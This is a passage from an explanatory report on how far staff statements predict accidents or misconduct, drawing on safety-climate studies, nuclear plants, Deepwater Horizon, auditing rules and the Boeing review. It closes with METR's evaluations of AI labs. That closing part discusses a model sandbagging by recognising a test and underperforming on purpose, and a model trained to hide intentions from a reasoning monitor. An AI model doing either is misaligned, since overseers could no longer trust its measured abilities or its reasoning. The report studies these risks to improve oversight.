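Group scores probably predict accidents better than individual scores because averaging cancels out some personal quirks, and because most individuals have no accidents, which leaves little to predict. Christian and colleagues also combined individual answers into a group score only if the members agreed reasonably well, so the −0.39 describes groups whose members shared a view.

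### Which came first

Suppose two warehouses take equal care, but a worker at one has a bad fall in March. In April a researcher asks staff at both to rate their workplace's safety and report injuries over the past year. Staff at the warehouse where the worker fell give lower ratings because they remember the fall. The researcher finds that lower ratings go with more injuries, but the ratings came after the fall and did not predict it.

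Most of the studies that Christian and colleagues pooled measured climate and accidents at about the same time, and many counted accidents that had already happened. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated the two directions:

| What came first | What came later | Average correlation | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Group's safety climate | −0.29 | 10 |
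| Group's safety climate | Injuries | −0.24 | 11 |
| Injuries | Individual's view of the climate | −0.16 | 32 |

Only the middle row is a prediction. The difference between −0.29 and −0.24 is too small to show that injuries affect climate more than climate affects injuries, but staff clearly revise their opinions after an accident. Beus and colleagues found only one study, of 49 workers, that compared individuals' views with later injuries.

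The −0.24 is also an average over very different workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in most settings lies between −0.65 and 0.18, so a climate score may predict injuries very well in some workplaces and be useless in others. Scores also lose predictive value over time, as the correlation weakened the longer researchers counted injuries after a survey.

Some survey questions predicted injuries better than others. Staff opinions of how committed managers were to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, the most consistent result across settings. Opinions of safety procedures and safety communication each had a correlation of 0.19, so groups that gave better ratings tended to have *more* injuries later. Those two figures come from only four samples each and could easily be chance. Still, they are a reason to be cautious when staff praise a lab's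 procedures.

Many questionnaires also asked how dangerous the job was. Beus and colleagues object that this isn't part of safety climate, since offshore drilling is risky even under a careful manager. Including these questions made the link between past injuries and climate look stronger than it was. An AI lab could make the same mistake by asking staff whether its next model will be dangerous, which measures their view of the technology more than of the lab.

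### When one person answers both questions

In many of these studies, the same person rated the climate and reported the accidents, often in a single sitting. This can produce a correlation even when climate and accidents are unrelated, because a worker in a bad mood may rate the company lower and also remember more near misses. Researchers call this *common-method bias*.

Suppose climate and accidents are unrelated, but mood accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in people's answers about each. The two sets of answers will then have a correlation of −0.20, which is stronger than the −0.14 that Christian and colleagues found for individuals.

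Christian and colleagues found that safety climate correlated more strongly with accidents from company or medical records than with accidents people reported themselves, the reverse of the expected pattern. For individuals, the correlation was −0.20 with recorded accidents and −0.13 with self-reported ones. For groups, it was −0.42 and −0.21, though only two samples of groups used self-reports.

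This comparison counts against the idea that shared mood explains the whole relationship, but it doesn't show that common-method bias is harmless. People forget accidents or keep them to themselves, and the noise this adds may have weakened the correlation more than the bias strengthened it. The studies that used records also covered different workplaces from those that didn't.

Accident records are also flawed, because staff don't report every accident. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees may leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, partly for fear of discipline. If staff hide more of their injuries where the safety climate is bad, the true relationship between climate and injuries could be stronger than the published one.

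### American nuclear plants

Nuclear accidents are closer than warehouse injuries to what people fear from AI, because nuclear staff work with a complex technology whose worst accidents are very rare and mostly harm outsiders. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed workers at 63 American nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those operating. They invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers in the summer of 2010, and 48 per cent responded, leaving 2,876 usable questionnaires, or about 46 per site.

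Serious accidents were too rare to study, so the researchers used smaller signs of trouble that the regulator and an industry body already collected from every plant. The table gives the correlation between a plant's average survey score and some of these measures. An asterisk marks a correlation too weak to distinguish from chance.

| Sign of trouble | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
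| Inspection findings that suggested a wider weakness | −0.39 | −0.20* |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23* | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01* | −0.25* |

Only the 2011 column tests whether the survey predicts later events, because the 2010 figures cover the whole calendar year, including several months before staff filled in the survey. The 2011 results are respectable. Sites whose staff had been less positive had more emergency shutdowns and more impurities in their systems, and neither measure depends on anyone's opinion. The survey score accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation between sites in shutdowns and about 20 per cent in impurities.

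Morrow and colleagues then checked how well the survey's nine parts, such as training quality and willingness to raise concerns, together predicted each measure. The nine parts were clearly best at predicting allegations to the regulator, where they explained 48 per cent of the differences between sites in 2011, or 39 per cent after adjusting for the number of predictors. The adjusted figure for emergency shutdowns was 6 per cent.

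But most of those allegations presumably came from the same workforce that answered the survey. People who tell a researcher that nobody listens to them are more likely to call the regulator, whether or not their plant is less safe. An outsider who takes many complaints as confirmation of poor survey results may be counting the same discontent twice.

One part of the survey asked workers about their own duty to safety, with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". The average answer was 6.54 out of 7, and these answers had little relationship with how a plant performed. Workers' answers about their managers and colleagues were more informative.

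### The Deepwater Horizon

Surveys can find real problems and still miss the one that causes a disaster. On 20 April 2010, a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and killed 11 people. BP was leasing the rig from Transocean. Five weeks earlier, Transocean had brought in two inspectors from Lloyd's Register to ask its crew about safety. The law firm Parker Waichman, citing The New York Times, reports that the inspectors held focus groups and individual interviews with at least 40 workers between 12 and 16 March.

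Workers told the inspectors that they often saw unsafe behaviour and feared reprisals for reporting mistakes, according to an excerpt from the Times published by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Some thought that drilling was taking priority over maintenance and making the equipment unreliable. One said, "We can only work around so much," and pointed out that the rig had not been in dry dock for nine years.

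Other answers were reassuring. Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) quotes the finding that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action on problems within the rig's immediate control. Transocean's own summary called overall safety management on the rig "relatively strong". The reassuring and worrying answers may well both have been honest, because a crew member can feel free to point out a loose railing but still be afraid to admit a mistake and sure that nobody ashore will pay for a dry dock.

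The crew described worrying habits on the rig, but they didn't really predict the disaster, because its immediate causes lay mostly elsewhere. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama set up, traced the blowout to a series of mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, another contractor. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that BP and Transocean changed the plan for closing up the well several times without first assessing the dangers, and that the crew had to make sense of conflicting pressure readings on the last day.

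The inspectors could hardly have learned this in March, because the fatal decisions hadn't been made yet and the survey didn't include BP's engineers or Halliburton's staff. Only 79 of the 126 people aboard on the day of the explosion worked for Transocean. An interviewer who speaks only to a lab's own employees could similarly miss a mistake by an outside firm that runs the lab's tests or hosts its models.

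Crews may also say such things on rigs that don't explode. SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* describes the British safety regulator's inspection of four Transocean rigs in the North Sea the year before. The inspectors found many strengths, but also a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". No comparable disaster followed on those four rigs. If fear of blame was common across the company's rigs, reports of it on one rig were a poor way to predict which would explode, though still a good reason to fix the problem.

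The case also shows why the injury studies are only a rough guide. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains that large accidents mostly arise from causes that ordinary workplace safety programmes don't address. The Chemical Safety Board's chairman complained that companies had watched personal injury rates while "virtually overlooking" dangers such as failing shutdown systems, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Transocean responded to the board's findings by saying it was "gratified" that the board had recognised its commitment to personal safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). Worker accidents were also the only measure at the nuclear plants with no reliable link to the overall survey score in either year.

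### Hotlines, whistleblowers and online reviews

Everyone who takes a survey answers the same questions, while hotline and whistleblower reports come from people who chose to speak. Four studies of corporate misconduct are often cited as evidence that such people are worth listening to. The studies support that conclusion but provide much less evidence about how often those people are right.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million employee reports to companies' internal hotlines. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines, much as the hospital units with better-led nurses reported more medication errors. Open companies may attract more reports, or managers may use the reports to fix problems before they reach a court. The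 study compared hotline use with later lawsuits and fines, so it is evidence that hotlines are useful. It doesn't show that the reports are generally accurate, because a company could get the same benefit even if a large share of them were mistaken.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) starts with 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and traces who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent.

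Insiders evidently know things that auditors miss. But a study that starts with exposed frauds leaves out accusations that were never confirmed, so it cannot show how often accusations are right. Suppose employees expose 17 out of 100 frauds. The study's figure would be 17 per cent whether they made 20 accusations in total, of which 85 per cent were right, or 1,700, of which 1 per cent were right.

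*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) is similarly limited because it covers only cases that led to enforcement, which leaves out baseless tips. It compared cases that involved a whistleblower with cases that didn't. Whistleblower cases ended in larger penalties for companies and longer prison sentences for executives, and regulators started proceedings sooner. Whistleblowers may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties anyway. Still, the study suggests that an insider's information helps a regulator build a case.

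Campbell and Shang (2022) came closest to testing accuracy, in *Tone at the Bottom*. They used software to find which language in employees' anonymous reviews of their companies on Glassdoor was associated with corporate misconduct. The same language also helped identify misconduct in data the software hadn't seen, even after they controlled for a company's size, industry, press coverage and past violations.

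That is evidence that employees as a group know something about misconduct and reveal it in their reviews, sometimes perhaps without meaning to. But nobody checked the reviews one by one, so the result doesn't show that any particular review is true. Official violations include only the misconduct that someone caught. The researchers' measure also predicted whistleblower complaints, so some of the employees who wrote bad reviews may have tipped off the authorities.

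### When an average describes a group

All the studies of groups turn individual answers into a single score. This makes sense only if the members broadly agree. Suppose two safety teams of eight people each answer the question "Can this team delay a launch?" on a scale from 1 (certainly not) to 5 (certainly):

- The first team answers 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 5.
- The second team answers 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1.

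Both teams have an average score of 4. On the first team, nearly everyone thinks the team could probably delay a launch. On the second, six people are certain it could and the other two are certain it couldn't, but those two may be the only ones who have tried to delay one.

The agreement index r_wg catches the difference. It compares the spread of a team's answers with the spread that would result if everyone answered at random:

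r_wg = 1 − (variance of the actual answers ÷ variance of random answers)

On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2. The first team's answers have a variance of about 0.29, so its r_wg is 0.86. The second team's have a variance of about 3.4, so its r_wg is negative, which researchers normally treat as zero. Christian and colleagues mention 0.70 as an acceptable minimum. By that rule, a researcher may report 4 as the first team's view but should report the second team as divided.

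A high r_wg can be misleading, because people rarely answer at random. If staff everywhere tick 4 or 5 out of politeness, every team will seem to agree, and the scores won't distinguish a careful team from a careless one. Researchers therefore also calculate the *intraclass correlation*, which compares how much answers differ between groups with how much they differ within them. One version, ICC(1), is the share of the variation in individual answers explained by group membership. The other, ICC(2), is the reliability of a group's average.

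The nuclear survey shows how different the two can be. Morrow and colleagues report a ratio, called F, that compares the spread of the site averages with the spread that individual differences alone would produce. For the overall score F was 3.71, with about 46 people per site. The standard formulas then give:

- ICC(1) = (3.71 − 1) ÷ (3.71 − 1 + 46), or about 0.06
- ICC(2) = (3.71 − 1) ÷ 3.71, or about 0.73

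Only about 6 per cent of the variation in people's answers was associated with which plant they worked at, so one worker's answer was very weak evidence about the plant. The average of 46 answers was reasonably dependable, with a reliability score, ICC(2), just above the usual minimum of 0.70. With eight people per site, ICC(2) would have been about 0.32, and much of the difference between two sites' averages would have depended on which eight people answered.

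Neither statistic can show that a group is right. If ten employees give the same wrong answer because they all read the same inaccurate launch announcement, their r_wg will be perfect.

### The people who didn't answer

A survey average also leaves out employees who don't respond. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, 60 of them respond, and 80 per cent of those agree that the lab takes safety seriously. The lab might then announce that 80 per cent of staff are positive, even though 40 employees didn't respond.

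Of the 100 employees, 48 said they are positive, 12 said they aren't, and 40 didn't respond. The true share who are positive could therefore be anywhere from 48 per cent, if none of the 40 is, to 88 per cent, if all of them are. The survey alone can't narrow this range, and surveying a larger company won't help if 40 per cent still don't respond. The margin of error often reported with a survey covers only chance variation in who is asked.

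It is still fairly safe to conclude that most staff are positive. Positive employees would be a minority only if at most one of the 40 who didn't respond were positive, which is hard to believe. The claim that four in five staff are positive relies on a guess about those 40. That guess could be wrong in either direction, since employees may ignore a survey because they fear the consequences or because they are content and busy.

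The range also depends on every answer being honest. If six of the 48 gave the safe answer instead of the honest one, the bottom of the range falls to 42 per cent.

### From reactors to AI labs

Research on other industries gives some reason to take staff opinion at AI labs seriously. Workers in very different jobs have known something about the risks around them, and there is no obvious reason why AI researchers would know less. But the link between staff opinion and accidents or misconduct could be quite a bit stronger or weaker at AI labs, for reasons that also make it hard to measure.

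There are too few AI labs to test whether staff surveys predict incidents at them. With 63 nuclear sites, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.25 to be distinguishable from chance. With ten labs, it has to be stronger than about 0.63, and none of the average correlations between safety climate and accidents comes close to that. Even if a survey of every frontier lab found that the one with the unhappiest staff had the worst incident, it would be very weak evidence that surveys predict incidents.

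The people who know most about safety testing are a small part of a lab. If a company has 1,000 employees and eight of them test models for dangerous abilities, all eight could change their survey answers from 5 to 1 and the company's average would fall by only 0.03. Reporting the eight separately would reveal the change, but they might then worry that managers could work out who said what.

Labs also have no agreed list of failures to count. The American nuclear regulator records emergency shutdowns the same way at every plant, so researchers can compare plants. An AI agent that breaks out of its test environment and a chatbot that gives a user dangerous advice are both failures, but it isn't clear how to weigh one against the other. Labs decide much of what they disclose, so a lab with more known incidents may just be more honest. The misconduct studies relied on fines, lawsuits and prosecutions,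 but much of what worries staff at AI labs breaks no law.

Climate also predicted injuries less well over longer periods. Studies that tested the relationship counted injuries for about nine months on average. A frontier lab may release several models and hire many people in that time, so a nine-month-old survey may describe a company that has since changed a good deal.

Smaller failures would make a better test than disasters, as they did at the nuclear plants. Labs could count tests that ended early, safeguards that outside testers broke, and launches that went ahead before a required review was complete. Researchers could then check whether the teams whose staff had sounded worried were the ones that cut their tests short, with the invented lab's six-day test as one case among many.

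## How do auditors and regulators in other industries treat what staff tell them?

Auditors and regulators routinely question staff, and over the decades they have written rules about how far to rely on the answers. They can't wait for researchers to settle how well staff opinion predicts trouble, because an auditor has to sign an audit opinion by a deadline and a regulator has to decide whether a plant may keep running.

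### Why asking isn't enough

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Auditors may question anyone with useful knowledge, from the finance director to a warehouse clerk. But under the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, they can't conclude that a control works from staff answers alone. A control is a check built into a company's routine, such as a second signature on large payments. By the same rule, an auditor couldn't conclude that the invented lab's release review works just because the engineer, the manager and the colleague all said it did.

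The rule limits what auditors may conclude from what staff say, but they may still use it to decide what to investigate. If a clerk mentions that managers sign blank forms, the auditor has good reason to examine the forms. When two pieces of evidence conflict, the auditor must do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of the audit.

The PCAOB also ranks evidence by how reliable it generally is:

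- A knowledgeable source outside the company is better than a source inside it.
- Evidence that auditors obtain directly is better than evidence they obtain indirectly.
- An original document is better than a copy.
- The company's own information is better when the company has effective controls over it.

The auditor could rerun part of the disputed test, which accountants call reperformance. If the lab rents its computers, the cloud company could confirm how long the original test ran. The lab's own log is weaker evidence than it looks, because before relying on company records, an auditor has to check that they are accurate and complete or test the controls over them.

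Two other rules in the standard apply to interviews. First, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, as with the ten employees who had all read the same launch announcement. Second, auditors who hand-pick items to examine can't project the results onto the rest. Likewise, if a lab suggests eight employees for interview, their answers can't be generalized to its other staff.

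Auditors don't always follow these rules. One failing listed in the SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* is responding to a risk of fraud only by asking questions. The American Accounting Association (2025) reports that in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2024, PCAOB inspectors thought the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46 per cent in 2023. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, and the figure covers many faults besides relying too much on what staff say, but it is still a poor record for a profession with clear rules and a full-time inspector.

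### The signed letter

Near the end of an audit, senior managers sign a letter to the auditor confirming a list of statements, the financial equivalent of a company representation. The PCAOB requires the signers to be managers who the auditor believes are responsible for and knowledgeable about the subject, "directly or through others", normally including the chief executive and chief financial officer. The auditor can't use the letter in place of other audit work, and must obtain it even when that work has found no problems.

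The letter is useful partly because an auditor can't know whether management has handed over everything relevant without asking management, as XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580 Written Representations* (2011), New Zealand's version of the international standard, points out. American managers also have to disclose any allegations of fraud they have received from employees or former employees. A lab's executives could sign a similar statement that they knew of no staff complaint about a shortened safety test. If a complaint later turned up in their inboxes, the auditor would have caught them in a false statement without having to decide whether the complaint was right.

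Under the PCAOB's rules, when other evidence contradicts a statement by management, the auditor must investigate and reconsider how far to trust management's other statements. If management refuses to sign its statements, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion, and the refusal is ordinarily enough reason to give no opinion at all or to resign.

Auditors sometimes need to know what managers intend, which only the managers can tell them. The New Zealand standard suggests checking whether the managers have carried out their earlier intentions, why they chose this course, and whether they are able to follow it. The same checks would suit a lab's promise to pause a release if a test went badly.

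The international board that wrote the original standard revised it partly because auditors seemed to be relying too much on these letters. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2008) explains that the old version told auditors to obtain a letter on important matters where they couldn't reasonably expect other evidence to exist. Some accountants wanted to keep that approach, but the board refused because it thought such situations would be extremely rare and the rule might encourage over-reliance. The board is probably right that they are rare in accounting, since most transactions leave records with a bank or a customer, but an AI lab's decision to stop a test early may leave no record outside the company.

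### Who was free to speak

Government auditors more often have to judge whether a programme works than whether its accounts are accurate, so they depend more on interviews. In the United States they follow *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the "Yellow Book", from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The latest revision applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

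The Yellow Book treats interviews as evidence whose objectivity, credibility and reliability the auditor has to evaluate. Testimony is generally stronger from people who can speak freely than from people who may feel intimidated. It is also stronger from an unbiased person with direct knowledge than from someone who is biased or knows only part of the story. Applied to the invented lab, these criteria don't produce a clear winner:

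| Witness | Free to speak? | Direct knowledge? | Unbiased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Only if managers can't learn who said what | Yes | May want to defend their own work |
| Manager | Probably, though lawyers may have advised caution | Of the approval, not the test | Has a decision to justify |
| Colleague | More than the engineer, since less is at stake | No | Probably |
| Former employee | Depends on the exit agreement | Of earlier tests only | Could be loyal or resentful |

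The engineer knows the most about the test but is the least free to speak. The Yellow Book has no formula for weighing knowledge against freedom. An auditor can help the engineer speak more freely, for example by holding the interview away from the office, but can't give the colleague direct knowledge of a test they didn't see.

An auditor who still doubts the evidence has several options under the Yellow Book, including seeking independent corroboration, narrowing the question, and reporting the limitation. Reporting the limitation is easy to neglect, but "We could not establish how long the test ran" is a legitimate audit finding, and it would embarrass a company that claims to keep careful records.

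### Nuclear plants in trouble

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that a company's statements about safety can be unreliable. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the operators of certain reactors to check soon for cracks around the nozzles in the reactor lid. Davis-Besse's operator asked for more time, supporting its request partly with statements about its past inspections, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The company later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million.

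In 2006 the NRC built safety culture into its routine oversight. The worse a plant performs, the more independent its safety culture assessment has to be. At a plant with moderate problems, the NRC may accept assessors from the same company if they aren't responsible for the areas they assess. Plants in the worst category still allowed to operate have to bring in outside assessors. NRC inspectors then check the outside assessors' work under procedure 95003, which includes interviewing staff and running focus groups themselves.

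The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends combining five methods to assess an organization's culture: documents, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation. It asks assessors to describe the culture they find before they judge it against a standard, which makes them less likely to see only what is on their checklist. When the methods disagree, assessors look for an explanation. If staff tick "I always question decisions" on a questionnaire but nobody questions anything in the meetings that assessors watch, the assessors learn more from the contradiction than from either result alone.

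The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy statement on safety culture isn't a regulation, so the agency can't fine a plant for having a bad culture. But it can inspect the plant more often and punish a company that retaliates against someone for raising a safety concern.

### Two hundred and fifty interviews at Boeing

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an outside review of how the company managed safety. The expert panel, whose members included specialists from NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. Its report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, draws on three kinds of evidence:

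- **Interviews.** The panel held more than 250, each lasting at least an hour, with Boeing and FAA employees. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a board member.
- **Surveys.** It analysed seven that Boeing and two unions had run.
- **Documents.** Boeing handed over more than 4,000 pages.

The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety culture. Boeing had an official channel for reporting concerns, Speak Up, but employees doubted it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel couldn't verify that managers recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Some managers who set pay and promotions could also end up investigating reports from their own part of the company.

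Some of the people the panel interviewed had jobs similar to those of a lab's safety testers. The FAA lets about 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs and carry out inspections on its behalf, though Boeing still pays them. Boeing had reorganised to protect their independence, and the panel thought this had helped. But some engineers said they hardly dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and the panel found that Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. An auditor who saw only the new organisation chart would have missed this.

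The panel also looked at how Boeing's pay rewarded safety. The chairman had told shareholders that safety "remains paramount", but product safety made up only about 4 per cent of the 2022 annual bonus award. Safety also counted in other parts of executive pay, so the figure isn't a full measure of Boeing's priorities, though it is better evidence of them than another statement would be.

The panel's method had several weaknesses. Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some interviewees said its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel set its criteria for evaluating the answers after the interviews, so it could have chosen criteria that fit an impression it had already formed. Its report mostly describes what "many" or "some" employees said, so readers can't tell whether a complaint came from five people or fifty. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information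 out of the report and stopped the panel from using assistants.

Accounts can also become more serious as they are retold. Koenig (2024), in *Boeing safety 'disconnect' ripped in scathing report*, reported that employees questioned whether they could raise issues without retaliation, which is close to the panel's wording. In the headline on Fortune's website, staff were "covering up quality issues for fear of retaliation". The panel had found that staff were hesitant to report issues, which is not the same as covering them up.

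### What the FAA had accepted

The regulator also failed in the Boeing case. In 2020 the FAA accepted that the safety management system at Boeing's airliner division, its formal process for finding and controlling risks, met the intent of the relevant standards. About three years later, the panel found that Boeing had concentrated on risk management, one of the system's four parts, and hadn't fully implemented all four. Many employees couldn't explain what the system was for. To the panel, Boeing's documents seemed written to comply with the rules rather than to tell an average employee what to do.

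In January 2024, while the expert panel was finishing its work, the cover over an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA spent six weeks checking production at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and the company failed 33 of the 89 aspects examined (37 per cent), according to Fortune (2024). The expert panel had learned that staff were confused about procedures and wary of reporting problems, but it took inspections at the factory to find out how often the work itself broke the rules.

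The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024 (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA's follow-up plan included more conversations with employees, along with extra inspections, production audits and weekly reviews of Boeing's performance figures.

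Boeing has since regained much of what it lost. After the door blew off, the FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. In May 2026 it supported an increase to 47, citing its inspectors' reviews of the production lines, according to AviationPros. Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026) reports that Boeing and the FAA had been alternating weeks on the final safety checks of new aircraft since September 2025. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing certify its own aircraft again, and said it would keep assessing the company's safety culture. These decisions are evidence that production has improved, but much weaker evidence that employees now trust Speak Up, because production lines can run well for a while even when staff are frightened.

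### Supervisors in the boardroom

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank began supervising behaviour and culture at banks and insurers, and hired organisational psychologists to do it. They look at how a board reaches decisions, for example whether directors challenge a dominant chief executive, because bad decisions can ruin a bank even if it has the right policies.

The supervisors read minutes and other documents, survey staff, interview people at several levels, and sit in on board meetings. Suppose every director says in an interview that debate is open, but the minutes of the last ten meetings record no disagreement, and at the next one a supervisor sees the chief executive speak first on every item while the others agree. This is the gap Argyris and Schön described between what people say they do and what they actually do. The supervisor can ask the board to explain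 it without accusing anyone of lying.

Directors may behave better with a supervisor in the room. The PCAOB likewise warns financial auditors that people may perform a procedure differently while an auditor is watching, and that an observation is evidence only about the moment when it took place. A board can easily stage one lively argument, but it would find it harder to make that argument consistent with the minutes, the survey and what junior staff say about how decisions reach them.

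The central bank mostly relies on discussion to get a board to change, but the board knows that the central bank also supervises the bank's finances and can judge its directors unfit. Dutch law also obliges supervised firms to cooperate.

### Rehearsed answers

Critics of culture assessments say that managers find out what assessors ask, train staff in the right vocabulary, and get a better result without changing how anyone works. The briefing by Boeing's lawyers shows how easily a company can reach its staff before the assessors do, but it doesn't prove coaching, because lawyers may simply explain people's rights.

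Employees could easily have rehearsed for some of the Boeing panel's questions. The panel found that most employees lacked "skillful awareness" of concepts such as Just Culture, the principle that a company shouldn't punish honest mistakes but should hold people responsible for reckless ones. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* lists safety-culture training for new manufacturing and quality employees among the company's responses. A future panel would probably hear better definitions of Just Culture, but couldn't tell from them whether a mechanic who admits a mistake is any safer from punishment. Boeing had measured its earlier safety training by how many people completed it, not by what they learned.

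Testing employees' vocabulary has some value, since an employee who has never heard of a reporting channel can't use it. But it measures how well the company trained them. Other parts of the panel's work were much harder to prepare for, such as reading the bonus formula or asking for figures on whether Boeing's measures to protect staff independence were working, which Boeing didn't supply.

### What an AI auditor can borrow

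Much of this needs no new law. Anyone who assesses a lab can require more than staff answers as proof that a safeguard works, choose whom to interview instead of accepting the lab's list, set the criteria before the first interview, and have executives sign a statement that the information they hand over is complete. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that labs could also do some of this themselves, through auditors who report directly to the board and have access to staff interviews, incident records and technical logs. They found little evidence that outside checks yet cover how a whole company is run, rather than only particular models and security certificates.

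An outsider's power to insist on answers is much harder to copy. A listed company needs an audit opinion, so its managers sign the letter the auditor requires. A nuclear operator needs a licence, and Boeing needs the FAA's approval to deliver aircraft. AI labs mostly let assessors in under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues point out that the labs can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. If a lab refuses a request, the assessor can publish the refusal, if the contract allows it, or walk away. The European Union's AI Office is a partial exception, because it has been able to fine companies that don't supply information it demands since August 2026. But it sends those demands to the company, so the answer is likely to be the company's statement rather than the engineer's own account.

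AI auditors also lack a settled standard to compare the answers with. An accountant who finds that a company booked a sale in the wrong year can look up the rule it broke. But an AI auditor who confirms that a test ran for six days instead of ten may still have no accepted way to judge whether six was enough. The auditor can hold a lab to its own policy, but this favours labs that promise little. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, which would need agreed standards before it could enforce them.

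A review like the Boeing panel's, which took about a year, would also be too slow for an AI lab. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. A lab on that schedule would release about three models before the review was finished.

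## What happened when outside reviewers relied on staff statements at AI labs?

METR's reviews of AI labs take weeks or months rather than a year, partly because METR accepts some of what a company tells it without checking. But METR publishes how it gathered its evidence, so outsiders can see where staff statements helped and where they were wrong.

### The assurance checklist

METR tested GPT-5 for three weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025, partly to find out whether the model could speed up AI research more than tenfold or mislead researchers about its own abilities. METR estimated that GPT-5 would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 15 minutes, a level of ability that seemed far too low to be dangerous.

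A capable model can still get a low score. OpenAI might have trained GPT-5 in a way that suppressed the relevant skills, or it might have had private tools that made the model much better. The model might also have recognised the test and done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This was plausible because in one run GPT-5 correctly identified the METR task it was working on.

METR couldn't rule all of this out by running more tests, so it used the assurance checklist to ask OpenAI to confirm the assumptions it was relying on. OpenAI summarised its answers in the system card for GPT-5:

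| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI said | If the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training hadn't taught the model to hide things | Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant skills or directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning | Innocent-looking reasoning would prove little |
| The model wasn't suddenly much better at sandbagging | Its abilities fitted the computing power used to train it | The model could have faked a low score |
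| OpenAI's researchers had seen nothing that contradicted METR's results | They knew of no such evidence, and of no tools that drastically improved performance | METR would have tested a weaker version of the model than OpenAI had |

The first row shows how much the tests depended on staff's answers. An automated monitor read GPT-5's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. That is reassuring if GPT-5 tends to write down its plans, but if training had taught it to leave out evidence of sandbagging, the monitor would have found nothing whether or not the model was sandbagging.

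METR couldn't verify OpenAI's answers. When it later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, METR said it had not independently checked the company's assurances and was assuming they were true. OpenAI had given more assurances by then, including that it didn't let the model do security-critical work without some human oversight.

One assurance had also changed. For GPT-5, OpenAI said it knew of no techniques or tools that drastically improved performance. For the later model, it said it had shared any such techniques with METR. The second statement could be true even if such techniques existed, so the two assurances are not equivalent. However, both are summaries of longer answers, so the difference may mean nothing.

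### A wrong answer about training

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked the report. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft on 20 August and later a critique by one of its own teams. It also completed a longer version of the checklist. METR published the checklist's questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

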